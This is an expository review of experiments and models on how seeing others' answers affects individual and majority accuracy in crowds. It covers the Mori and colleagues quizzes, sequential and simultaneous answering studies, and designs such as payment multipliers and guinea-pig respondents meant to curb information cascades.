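The majority's accuracy barely changed because gains in some runs cancelled out losses in others. We can see this by grouping the runs by how well students did alone.

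| Students who were right alone | Runs in 2011 | Wrong majority with counts | Runs in 2010 | Wrong majority with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45% | 60 | 49 | 34 | 31 |
| Near half | 43 | 16 | 52 | 26 |
| At least 55% | 137 | 11 | 114 | 6 |

In 2011, seeing the counts changed 11 majorities from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. In 2010, it changed three from wrong to right and six from right to wrong. All 11 majorities that became wrong in 2011 were on questions that fewer than three quarters of the students got right alone, and nine were on questions that 55% to 65% got right alone.

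In the remaining runs, which were near-even, the majority of people answering alone is wrong about half the time. When people saw counts, the final majority was wrong in fewer than half of these runs in 2011, exactly half in 2010, and 18 of 38 in the further session. In total, it was wrong in 60 of 133 runs, or 45%, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The few students who knew the answer to a very hard question did not reliably lead the others to it.

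### Agreement becomes a weaker sign of truth

Someone who sees only the final result might judge it by how strongly people agree. When the students in 2011 answered alone, at least three quarters of them agreed on the right option in 46 runs and on the wrong option in 8. When students saw all the counts, at least that many agreed on the right option in 137 runs and on the wrong one in 42. Strong agreement was right 85% of the time when students answered alone and 77% of the time when they saw the counts.

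| Quiz | Strong agreement that was right, alone | Last five answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 60 of 68 (88%) | 100 of 125 (80%) | 128 of 173 (74%) |
| 2011 | 46 of 54 (85%) | 83 of 95 (87%) | 137 of 179 (77%) |
| Further session | 55 of 63 (87%) | not tested | 143 of 209 (68%) |

The loss is clearest in the further session. When at least three quarters of the students agreed, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with about 66% across all runs, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that the majority was right.

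In 2011, students who saw only the last five answers agreed strongly much more often than students answering alone, and their agreement was just as reliable. In 2010, however, agreement was already less reliable after five answers. The safest reading is that agreement becomes less reliable as people see more earlier answers, and that nobody has found the number at which this starts.

### The questions that the main analysis leaves out

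Mori and colleagues left out the runs in which fewer than 45% of the students were right when answering alone. This is reasonable for estimating how herders copy, but it distorts a comparison of accuracy.

Counts do the most harm to the average student's accuracy on these questions. Of the 60 runs excluded in 2011, 24 had 35% or fewer correct answers when students answered alone, and at least 35 did when students saw counts. (In all, 62 runs ended that low with counts, and at most 27 of those can have come from the runs that Mori and colleagues kept.) Students who half-remembered the wrong composer saw that many others had given the same answer, and some of the remaining students then gave it too.

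Leaving these runs out has the opposite effect on the majority. A majority that is already wrong can only improve, and all 11 corrected majorities are in the excluded runs. In the 180 remaining runs, the majority was wrong about 12% of the time when people answered alone and 15% when they saw counts. In 2010, the figures were 16% and 19%. The filtered data therefore make the counts look better for individuals and worse for the group than the full data do.

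### Why the two measures separate

Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use a small example to show how seeing earlier answers can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. Three groups of three people each include two who would answer correctly alone and one who would not. When everyone answers alone, six of the nine people are right, and so are all three majorities. The people then answer in turn and see the earlier answers. In two groups, someone who is right answers first and the person who would have been wrong copies them, so all three are right. In the third group, the person who is wrong answers first and one other copies them. Seven of the nine people are now right, but only two of the three majorities are.

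Yang and Grenier compare this to gerrymandering. The extra correct answers come in groups that would have had a correct majority anyway, while another group loses a few correct answers that it needed for a majority.

They also looked for this pattern in the quiz data and three other experiments, using questions that 40% to 60% of people got right alone. In the quiz and the other two experiments where people answered in turn, a two-peaked distribution fitted the groups' results better than a single-peaked one. When people answered alone, a single peak fitted better. The counts had therefore pushed similar groups towards opposite answers.

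### People who answer in turn

The other two experiments come from Frey and van de Rijt (2021), *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*. The first, in a laboratory, used groups of 10 to 14 people and 30 two-option questions about art, history, equations, geometry and the sizes of shapes. In each of eight sessions, one group answered in turn and saw how many earlier people had chosen each option, while another group answered without seeing any counts. Unlike the quiz students, the people who saw counts did not answer alone first.

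Frey and van de Rijt analysed the 25 questions that most people got right alone. Over eight sessions, these gave 200 majority answers in each condition. The majority was right 179 times (89.5%) when people answered alone and 160 times (80%) when they saw counts. The groups without counts did better in seven sessions and tied in the other. Yet the individuals who saw counts were more accurate than those who didn't, as in the example of the three groups.

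Most people who answered alone got the other five questions wrong, such as who was married to Helen of Troy. On these questions, the majority was right 57.5% of the time with counts and 35% without. Across all 30 questions, the majority was right in 183 of 240 cases (76%) with counts and 193 (80%) without. That is a loss of about four points, compared with 9.5 on the easier questions alone.

Frey and van de Rijt had predicted this reversal for the majority. When people lean towards the wrong answer, the majority of a large group whose members answer alone is almost certain to be wrong, whereas a group that answers in turn may start with a couple of correct answers and follow them. They had also predicted that individuals would do worse on such questions, but in the laboratory individual accuracy on the five questions rose from 41% to 57%. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early votes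 for the correct answer may have drawn later people's attention to the reasons for it. That is plausible for geometry, where people can check an answer once they have a reason to, but less so for the question about Helen's husband.

Their second experiment ran online with groups of 15 and 100 people. On the questions that most people got wrong when answering alone, 9% of the majorities in groups of 100 were right without counts and 30% were right with them. In groups of 15, counts made no difference to how often the majority was right. Individual accuracy on these questions hardly changed with counts, going from 42% to 41% in groups of 15 and from 38% to 37% in groups of 100.

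On easier questions, the groups of 100 recovered from early mistakes if the sequence was long enough. On difficult ones, a wrong majority showed no sign of correcting itself. This may be partly because people relied more on the counts as the sequence grew. When the share of earlier people who were right rose by ten percentage points, the next person's odds of being right rose by about 27% among the first 50 people and 45% among the second 50. These figures allow for differences in question difficulty, because easy questions would produce such a link on their own.

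Yang and Grenier reproduced the results of both experiments with a single model. In the model, a person's chance of choosing an option is a weighted average of her chance of choosing it alone and a curve that exaggerates the majority, so that a 60% majority counts as 69%. The curve gets more weight as the number of earlier answers grows. For the laboratory groups and the quiz, Yang and Grenier set the weights so that a person's own judgement counts as much as three earlier answers, close to the 2.9 in the averaging rule that fitted the 2011 quiz. For the online groups, they needed about 12. Because they chose these values to reproduce the results, the match shows only that one mechanism could produce them all.

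### People who answer at the same time

When everyone answers alone first, one person's early mistake can't steer the rest. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) reports 60 trials, each with 20 people who answered alone, saw how the others had answered, and answered again. A typical question asked whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives.

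Average accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups where most people started out right and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 where most started out wrong. Across these 59 groups, which exclude one that was evenly split, individuals gained about 2.4 points on average.

Seeing the counts rarely changed which answer had the majority. None of the groups that started with a correct majority became less accurate, and only four of those that started with a wrong majority became more accurate, so the counts overturned no correct majorities and at most four wrong ones. The counts did make existing majorities larger. In one trial, 47% of the group gave the correct answer at first, but 74% favoured the wrong one after seeing the others' answers. Becker and colleagues point out that the original margin was so narrow that a single missing answer could have changed the result.

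People who were wrong at first changed their answers more often than people who were right, 21% of the time against 13%. If those rates had applied in every group, wrong majorities would have shrunk. In a group with 12 wrong and 8 right, two or three people would have moved to the right answer and about one to the wrong one. Wrong majorities grew instead, so whether people switched must have depended mainly on whether they were outnumbered, and only a little on whether they were right.

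*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a similar problem in laboratory groups that revised their answers after seeing one another's. Each question had one correct answer that people could work out by logic, but some also suggested a compelling wrong answer, and groups often got those questions wrong. People who had admitted they weren't sure learned more from the others than people who had confidently given the wrong answer.

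### Numbers are easier to share than votes

Many of the experiments on whether influence harms a crowd's judgement asked for numbers, so they are only partly comparable with a yes-or-no quiz. In the best known, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), people estimated the answers to factual questions, saw information about other people's estimates, and estimated again. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that influence harms the crowd. Farrell replied in the same year that individuals in the experiment had become more accurate.

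Becker and colleagues use algebra to explain how individuals can become more accurate while their group's average does not. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. Their own squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000, and the variance is 900. If they talk and both settle on 110, the variance falls to zero and each person's squared error falls to 100, but the squared error of their average is still 100. Because their answers are now the same, an onlooker can no longer tell how uncertain they were.

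*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a modelling study that follows up Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, concludes that the net effect of social influence depends on how varied the group's initial estimates are and how far they are from the truth.

Voters can't choose an answer in between. A group can split 60 to 40 between Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, but nobody can answer "60% Tchaikovsky", so people who move towards the group have to move to one side. Becker and colleagues show that sharing numerical estimates before a vote can make the average estimate more accurate but the vote less accurate. In their example, a committee must decide whether to build some software or buy it for $100,000, and building would cost less. After discussion, the members' average estimate of the building cost falls from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the true cost. But two members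 who had correctly put the cost below $100,000 raise their estimates above it, so the vote for buying rises from 60% to 80%.

### When other people's guesses help without adding information

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Agranov and colleagues. Some groups saw everybody's balls, and others saw both the balls and the past guesses. With q at 0.6, players who also saw the guesses were right about 5% more often, averaged over the rounds. They also agreed with each other about 10% more, and when a group had a clear majority, that majority was right 4% more often.

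Players relied on the guesses mainly when the tally was close. In those cases, players who saw only the balls picked the better-supported colour 73% of the time, compared with 79% for those who also saw the guesses. Players who scored low on a short IQ test used the guesses about as much as those who scored high, and both groups benefited.

If each of the seven other players read a close tally correctly 73% of the time, and their misreadings were independent, the majority of the seven would be right 91% of the time. Players would then have gained 18 percentage points by copying that majority whenever the tally was close. They actually gained six. Because the others also copied each other, the highest accuracy possible from copying was below 91%, but there is no sign that players copied too much.

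The same experiment included a version closer to the quiz, where players saw only their own balls and the others' guesses. They did significantly better than players who saw only their own balls. By the last round, a perfect reasoner would be right 81% of the time from her own balls, 90% if she also saw the others' guesses, and over 99% if she saw all the balls. Larger groups did better when players saw everyone's balls and guesses, but groups of four did as well as groups of eight when players saw the others' guesses without their balls. Each extra person brings new evidence, but others can learn little of it from the guesses once people start to copy.

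Two features of this game protect players from the problem seen in the quiz. Players get new evidence in every round, so if the early majority is wrong, they see more and more balls that contradict it. They also all guess at once and then guess again, so nobody's first mistake carries special weight. Even so, the result may depend on having a large enough group. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment with pairs in which seeing the other player's guesses made no significant difference. People who answer together over several rounds can also fail to allow for copying when they add up each other's answers. Eyster and colleagues' students did, and they would have earned more by ignoring each other.

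### Who answers first, and how hard the task is

In the studies described so far, people answered in random order. Outside the laboratory, people often choose when to speak, and confident people may speak sooner. In 2020, Tump, Pleskac and Kurvers studied a task in which people chose when to answer and could see earlier answers. They found that the quality of a cascade depended on how accuracy, confidence and speed were related.

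When people copy earlier answers, the group's accuracy can depend heavily on who answers first. In the group of seven described earlier, three people answer alone and the other four copy whichever option is ahead. Suppose three of the seven have clues that are right 80% of the time and the other four have clues that are right 57% of the time, which keeps the average accuracy at two thirds. If all seven answer alone, the majority is right 83% of the time. If the three best-informed people answer first and the rest copy, the majority is right 90% of the time. If three of the less-informed people answer first and the rest copy, it is right only 60% of the time.

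This improves accuracy in groups where more confident people know more, but reduces it on trick questions, where the most confident people may be wrong.

Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) reported an online experiment in which 699 people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards while seeing what others in their group had chosen. People conformed more when the task was harder, and copied more in larger groups. Large groups on hard tasks were therefore most likely to herd, while small groups and groups on easier tasks benefited from the wisdom of the crowd.

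*A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* explains that researchers describe conformity with two numbers: the weight a person puts on other people's choices instead of their own experience, and an exponent θ that sets how far they exaggerate the majority. A person who relies entirely on others' choices joins a 60% majority 60% of the time if θ is 1, and 77% of the time if θ is 3. People who conform more on hard tasks exaggerate the majority when it is least likely to be right.

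### Conditions under which counts help or hurt

The results above are consistent with each other once we account for how often people are right alone, whether they answer in turn or together, and whether we score the individual or the majority. The table shows two simple rules applied to a group of seven. Under the first, three people answer alone and the other four copy the majority answer of those three. Under the second, all seven answer alone and then everyone adopts the majority answer.

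| Each person's accuracy alone | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, alone | 40.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Average person, in turn | 37.3% | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| Average person, together | 29.0% | 71.0% | 96.7% |
| Majority, alone | 29.0% | 71.0% | 96.7% |
| Majority, in turn | 35.2% | 64.8% | 89.6% |
| Majority, together | 29.0% | 71.0% | 96.7% |

When people tend to get a question right, seeing counts makes the average person more accurate, and the gain is much larger if everyone answers alone first than if people answer in turn. The majority answer becomes less accurate when people answer in turn but stays as accurate when everyone answers alone first. When people tend to get a question wrong, counts make the average person less accurate, especially if everyone answers alone first. The majority answer becomes slightly more accurate if people answer in turn, because early answers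 that happen to be right can lead the group to the right answer.

Real people copy less completely than this, but most of the experiments found changes in the same direction. Frey and van de Rijt's results match the rows for answering in turn, apart from the individual gain on tricky questions in the laboratory, and Becker and colleagues' results match the rows for answering together. One exception comes from Yang and Grenier's simulations, where people who answer together can lose a correct majority if they rely very heavily on each other over many rounds.

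The quiz fits the rows for answering in turn, even though its students first answered alone, because the counts they saw came from students who had already seen counts. The experimenters had everyone's independent answers and could have shown counts of those instead.

Copying can also improve accuracy when people tend to err in one direction. In *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, mock juries reached correct verdicts more often when jurors voted in turn than when they voted at the same time. Simultaneous juries acquitted too many guilty defendants, and voting in turn offset this bias by making jurors more willing to vote guilty, whatever their private clue. Wrong convictions occurred only when jurors voted in turn, and they were extremely rare.

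Whether counts help the average person over a set of questions therefore depends on the mix of questions. With the copying rule in the table, the gain at 60% and the loss at 40% are both 2.7 points, so equal numbers of questions at the two levels would cancel out. The 2011 quiz had 137 runs in which at least 55% of the students were right alone and 60 in which under 45% were, and the average student was more accurate with the counts than alone. But Mori and colleagues picked the questions and dropped the worst performers from the year before, and Becker and colleagues picked the thresholds that determined how many of their groups started out wrong. Either team could have changed the size of the average gain, and perhaps its sign, by choosing harder or trickier questions.

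## Can other displays or rewards stop a wrong majority from growing?

In the quiz rounds with plain counts, a correct answer paid the same however many people had chosen it, so a student who didn't know the answer lost nothing by copying. Mori and colleagues changed the payment in the last round of both the 2011 quiz (104 students) and the further session (120 students), while keeping the same 120 questions.

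### Paying more for the less popular answer

In this round, a correct answer earned more points if fewer people had chosen it. The screen replaced the two counts with a multiplier for each option, which for the t-th person was

multiplier = t / (number of earlier people who chose the option + 1).

A correct answer earned that many points. Suppose the 32nd person follows 22 answers for Beethoven and 9 for Tchaikovsky. The multipliers are 32/23 = 1.39 for Beethoven and 32/10 = 3.2 for Tchaikovsky. The table shows what a student who knows nothing can expect to earn.

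| How she answers | Average points if Beethoven is right | Average points if Tchaikovsky is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always Beethoven | 1.39 | 0 |
| Beethoven 70% of the time | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Always Tchaikovsky | 0 | 3.20 |

Only the second row pays the same whichever composer is right. Its 70% is almost exactly Beethoven's share of the earlier answers, 23/33. Any other mixture earns less than 0.97 in one of the two cases, so a student gets the best guaranteed result by choosing each option with probability proportional to its count. Game theorists call this a max-min strategy because it maximises the minimum payoff.

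Mori and colleagues call the strategy optimal because they assume that a herder can't put any probability on either answer. A student who can estimate the probabilities should pick the composer with the higher average payoff. If she thinks a 22 to 9 majority for Beethoven is right 80% of the time, Beethoven earns her 1.11 points on average and Tchaikovsky 0.64. If she thinks the two are equally likely, Beethoven earns 0.70 and Tchaikovsky 1.60.

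The payment also affects students with a faint memory. Someone who is 65% sure of Beethoven earns 0.90 points on average by saying Beethoven and 1.12 by saying Tchaikovsky, so she earns more by giving the answer she thinks is wrong. That slows the growth of a wrong majority, but others can no longer tell from her answer which option she believes.

### Why proportional choice prevents lock-in

Suppose that a share h of the group are herders who choose in proportion to the counts, and the rest know the answer. If a share x of the earlier answers were right, the next person is right with probability

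f(x) = (1 − h) + h·x.

The chance that the next person is right exceeds x, the share of right answers so far, by (1 − h)(1 − x), where h is the share of herders. This difference is positive until everyone is right, so the share of right answers tends to keep rising. With 80% herders and 30% of answers right so far, the next person is right 44% of the time. Mori and colleagues prove that no other way of responding to the share has this property for every h below 100%.

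The recovery can be extremely slow, however. The share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t^(1 − h), so with 80% herders it halves when the number of answers grows 32-fold. With 97% herders, the number has to grow about ten billion-fold, so a crowd of 50 would need some 540 billion answers. Proportional choice therefore prevents permanent lock-in on the hardest questions, but makes no practical difference to them.

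### What the students did

Real herders followed the proportional rule closely when between a quarter and three quarters of earlier people had chosen an option, which corresponds to multipliers between 4/3 and 4. Once an option's share passed 75%, herders still chose it only about three quarters of the time. When earlier answers are split 28 to 3, for example, the multipliers are 1.1 and 8. A proportional chooser would join the minority about 12% of the time, but the herders did so about twice as often. Mori and colleagues suggest that some of them preferred long shots.

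With multipliers instead of plain counts, the estimated share of herders above which a crowd can lock in a wrong majority rose from 86.0% to 95.7% in the further session and from 86.5% to 96.7% in the 2011 quiz. But below the plain-count threshold, herders were right less often with multipliers, because some chose the long shot even when the majority was right. For example, if 80% of the crowd are herders and at most 75% of herders join the majority, then at most 75% of herders are right once the crowd settles. The curve fitted to the 2011 plain counts implies that about 84% would be right.

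Mori and colleagues' table of results lets us compare the two rounds directly. The averages below use the midpoints of its bands, as before.

| | 2011, counts | 2011, multipliers | Further session, counts | Further session, multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average student right | 66% | 64% | 65% | 63% |
| Runs in which at least three quarters agreed | 179 | 140 | 209 | 151 |
| Share of those runs that agreed on the right answer | 77% | 83% | 68% | 79% |

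Individuals were slightly less accurate with multipliers than with plain counts, but strong agreement was rarer and more trustworthy. The majority answer was right about as often with either display.

Among the 344 runs that Mori and colleagues kept for their main analysis, the final majority was wrong in 51 with counts and 40 with multipliers. Most of the improvement came from questions with an estimated h between about 60% and 80%, where wrong majorities fell from 17 to 8. On the hardest questions, with h around 97%, they fell only from 34 to 32. The overall difference of 11 runs could be due to chance.

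Because the errors were large near an even split, Mori and colleagues conclude only that the multipliers raised the threshold. They also point out that they observed only the average behaviour of herders. If a quarter of herders always chose the minority and the rest always joined the majority, the average could look much like proportional choice at some counts. They suggest letting people divide a vote between the options, which would show whether individuals choose proportionally.

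The design also leaves it unclear why the students copied less. The payment and the display changed together, and a student may be less inclined to follow "1.4" than "22 people". The multiplier round always came last, after students had seen plain counts for the same question. The stakes were also tiny, since a point in the further session was worth one yen, about one US cent.

### Other rewards for going against the crowd

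In 1992, Banerjee considered a simpler reward, a bonus for the first person to find the right option. In that model, many options lie along a line and only one of them pays. A small bonus changes nothing. With a larger one, people who have a clue of their own keep following it for longer, but they still join the others once so many have chosen the same option that the evidence from those choices outweighs the bonus. Banerjee adds that a large enough reward for originality could eliminate herding, but that it is hard to see how anyone could pay it to people choosing a restaurant.

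A theoretical result gives one reason to reward dissent. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* works out how each person should choose if the goal is to help everyone in the queue. Under a condition on the clues that often holds, people should lean against whichever option currently looks better, and more strongly the better it looks. A person who does this is slightly less likely to be right, but her choice reveals more about her clue to the people after her.

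But a taste for being different doesn't always help. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) shows that wanting to differ from those before them can itself cause people to herd, and that a desire to conform may reduce herding. This could happen because, if people dislike repeating an earlier choice, anyone who does repeat it must have strong evidence, which makes the choice more persuasive.

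Most laboratory evidence on rewards outside the quiz concerns rewards that encourage conformity. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated Anderson and Holt's game, then rewarded players for conforming with each other, as some official proceedings reward reports that agree with earlier ones. They observed substantial cascades.

Unlike changes to the display, rewards for accuracy can be given only if someone eventually learns the right answer.

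### Making the first people answer alone

The oldest proposal is to stop the first few people, known as guinea pigs, from seeing anyone else's answer. Their answers then reveal their own clues, and everyone after them can see a set of independent answers. Banerjee argued that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to this. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2000; journal version 2002) studied the proposal from the point of view of a social planner and of a firm selling a product, and suggested that firms' promotions to early customers are a way to overcome the herd externality.

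*Multi-Issue Social Learning* (Bahar, Arieli and colleagues, 2016) credits Lones Smith with the idea, in 1991, and credits Sgroi with calculating the best number of guinea pigs for any group size. That number grows with the group, but the guinea pigs' share of the group shrinks towards zero, so nearly everyone in a very large group ends up right. The paper's simulations use clues that are right 60% of the time. The second column of the table is calculated for perfect reasoners who see every earlier answer.

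| Group size | Everyone sees earlier answers | Best number answer alone first | Answers in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 68.0% | 70.3% (10 alone) | 72.4% (layers of 7) |
| 50 | 68.5% | 73.7% (16 alone) | 75.9% (layers of 11) |
| 100 | 68.9% | 79.0% (30 alone) | 81.1% (layers of 21) |

The figures are averages over the whole group. In the group of 100, the first 30 people, who answer without seeing anyone else's answers, are right 60% of the time, and the other 70 are right about 87% of the time. The first 30 would have been right 68% of the time if they had seen each other's answers.

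The last column shows a refinement in which the first layer of 21 people answer alone, the next 21 see only the first layer's answers, and so on. If the first layer agrees clearly, the second copies it and loses nothing. If the first layer is almost evenly split, people in the second follow their own clues and add 21 independent answers.

These figures come from theory and simulation, and experiments in which only the first respondents answer alone are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from groups in which everyone answered alone before seeing the others' answers. Those groups rarely lost a correct majority, but they also rarely corrected a wrong one (see the previous section).

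In the experiment in Sgroi's *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, people chose when to answer and paid a penalty for waiting. They gained from watching those who answered earlier, but cascades were widespread, and some early mistakes started herds on the wrong option. Many people who had followed a majority that turned out to be wrong waited even longer in later decisions, which Sgroi thinks probably made matters worse.

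### Hiding the counts until one option is clearly ahead

A website could keep the counts blank until a fixed number of people have answered, which is the guinea-pig design again. It could instead wait for a clear lead. Suppose that clues are right 60% of the time and the site shows nothing until one option leads by six. Someone who sees a blank learns only that neither option has that lead yet, so she should follow her own clue. Once the counts appear, everyone should copy the leader, which is right with probability

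1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)⁶) = 91.9%.

On average, 25 people answer before the counts appear, and in a group of 100 the average person is right about 84% of the time. That is better than having a fixed 30 people answer alone, because the site shows the counts sooner when the answers agree and later when they don't.

Real people would probably gain less from hiding. Someone who needs odds of 2 to 1 before she contradicts her clue, as the players in Weizsäcker's pooled data did, would already follow her clue until one option led by three. If everyone did this and knew that the others did too, the group would settle on the right option 77% of the time without any hiding, instead of 69%.

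The method also makes crowds less accurate on questions that mislead people. If each person is right only 40% of the time, waiting for a lead of six makes the crowd right 8% of the time, compared with 31% when the counts are shown to people who reason as if their clues were good. Site operators who don't know which questions are misleading can't tell in advance whether hiding the counts will help. This result, too, is theoretical, and no experiment appears to have tested it.

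Smirnov and Starkov (2024), in *Designing Social Learning*, give a related argument for withholding weak evidence, though they don't propose hiding or delaying counts. In their model, people buy a product only if they expect to like it, and each buyer then writes a review to help later customers. A mildly bad review may stop the next person from buying, and if nobody buys, nobody learns more about the product. Reviewers therefore do best to report very good and very bad experiences truthfully and to be vague about middling ones. The model is purely theoretical, and the problem it addresses doesn't arise in a quiz, because every quiz answer is recorded, while people who decline to buy leave no review.

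### Showing the order, or only one of the counts

Showing answers in the order people gave them lets later people see when someone breaks away from a majority. This helped players in the comparison that Cavatorta and colleagues describe, but it does not reliably correct a wrong majority. Players in Goeree and colleagues' experiment saw every guess in order, and most of their wrong cascades still re-formed after breaking.

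Cavatorta and colleagues also tested a display that shows how many people chose one option but not how many chose the other. In theory, a cascade can never form on the hidden option. They put 195 people in groups of 3, 10 or 19 and asked each player, before she saw her clue, what she would choose for every possible count and either clue. A player who sees a count of zero and has a clue favouring the visible option should always choose that option. Players did so 71% of the time in groups of 3, 46% in groups of 10 and 41% in groups of 19. At a count of zero, about half the players in the two larger groups would have chosen the hidden option whatever their clue.

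The display was meant to tilt choices towards the visible option, which perfect reasoners in the larger groups would choose almost 60% of the time. Real players chose it no more than 40% of the time. Cavatorta and colleagues warn against using the theory alone to decide which choice to make visible. The same warning applies to the guinea-pig designs, which also depend on people reading an unusual display correctly.

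### Showing fewer answers

Two theoretical models summarised by Cavatorta and colleagues suggest that early mistakes have less influence when people see fewer earlier answers. In Guarino and Jehiel's model, people who reason imperfectly give the earliest clues too much weight. This bias grows with the number of earlier people they can see, and disappears if they see only the last one. In Larson's model, people see a summary of past choices and can't correct for the influence of earlier choices on later ones, so including even a few old choices can make errors persist.

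The main experimental evidence comes from the 2010 and 2011 quizzes. In them, showing only the last five answers reduced the individual gain but made agreement more trustworthy, though repetition may explain part of the difference.

Which answers people see may matter more than how many. Bahar and colleagues propose an arrangement for groups where nobody can control who answers first. They call a few randomly chosen people celebrities, though these people know no more than anyone else. Celebrities see the answers of all the ordinary people before them, and ordinary people see only the celebrities' answers. Most early respondents are ordinary people who see no earlier answers, so the first celebrity sees many independent answers, and the ordinary people after her can copy her.

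In simulations with 1,000 people, 20 celebrities and clues that were right 60% of the time, the average person was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% when everyone could see everyone. When clues were right 90% of the time, accuracy rose only from 98.8% to 99.1%. The simulated people went with the majority of the answers they could see and their own clue. A real person might not trust a single celebrity who has no special knowledge.

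No arrangement can prevent all mistakes, because someone has to act on a private clue before others can learn from it. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) proves that the number of wrong answers must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size, even with the best choice of who sees whose answers and even if people sacrifice their own accuracy to help others.
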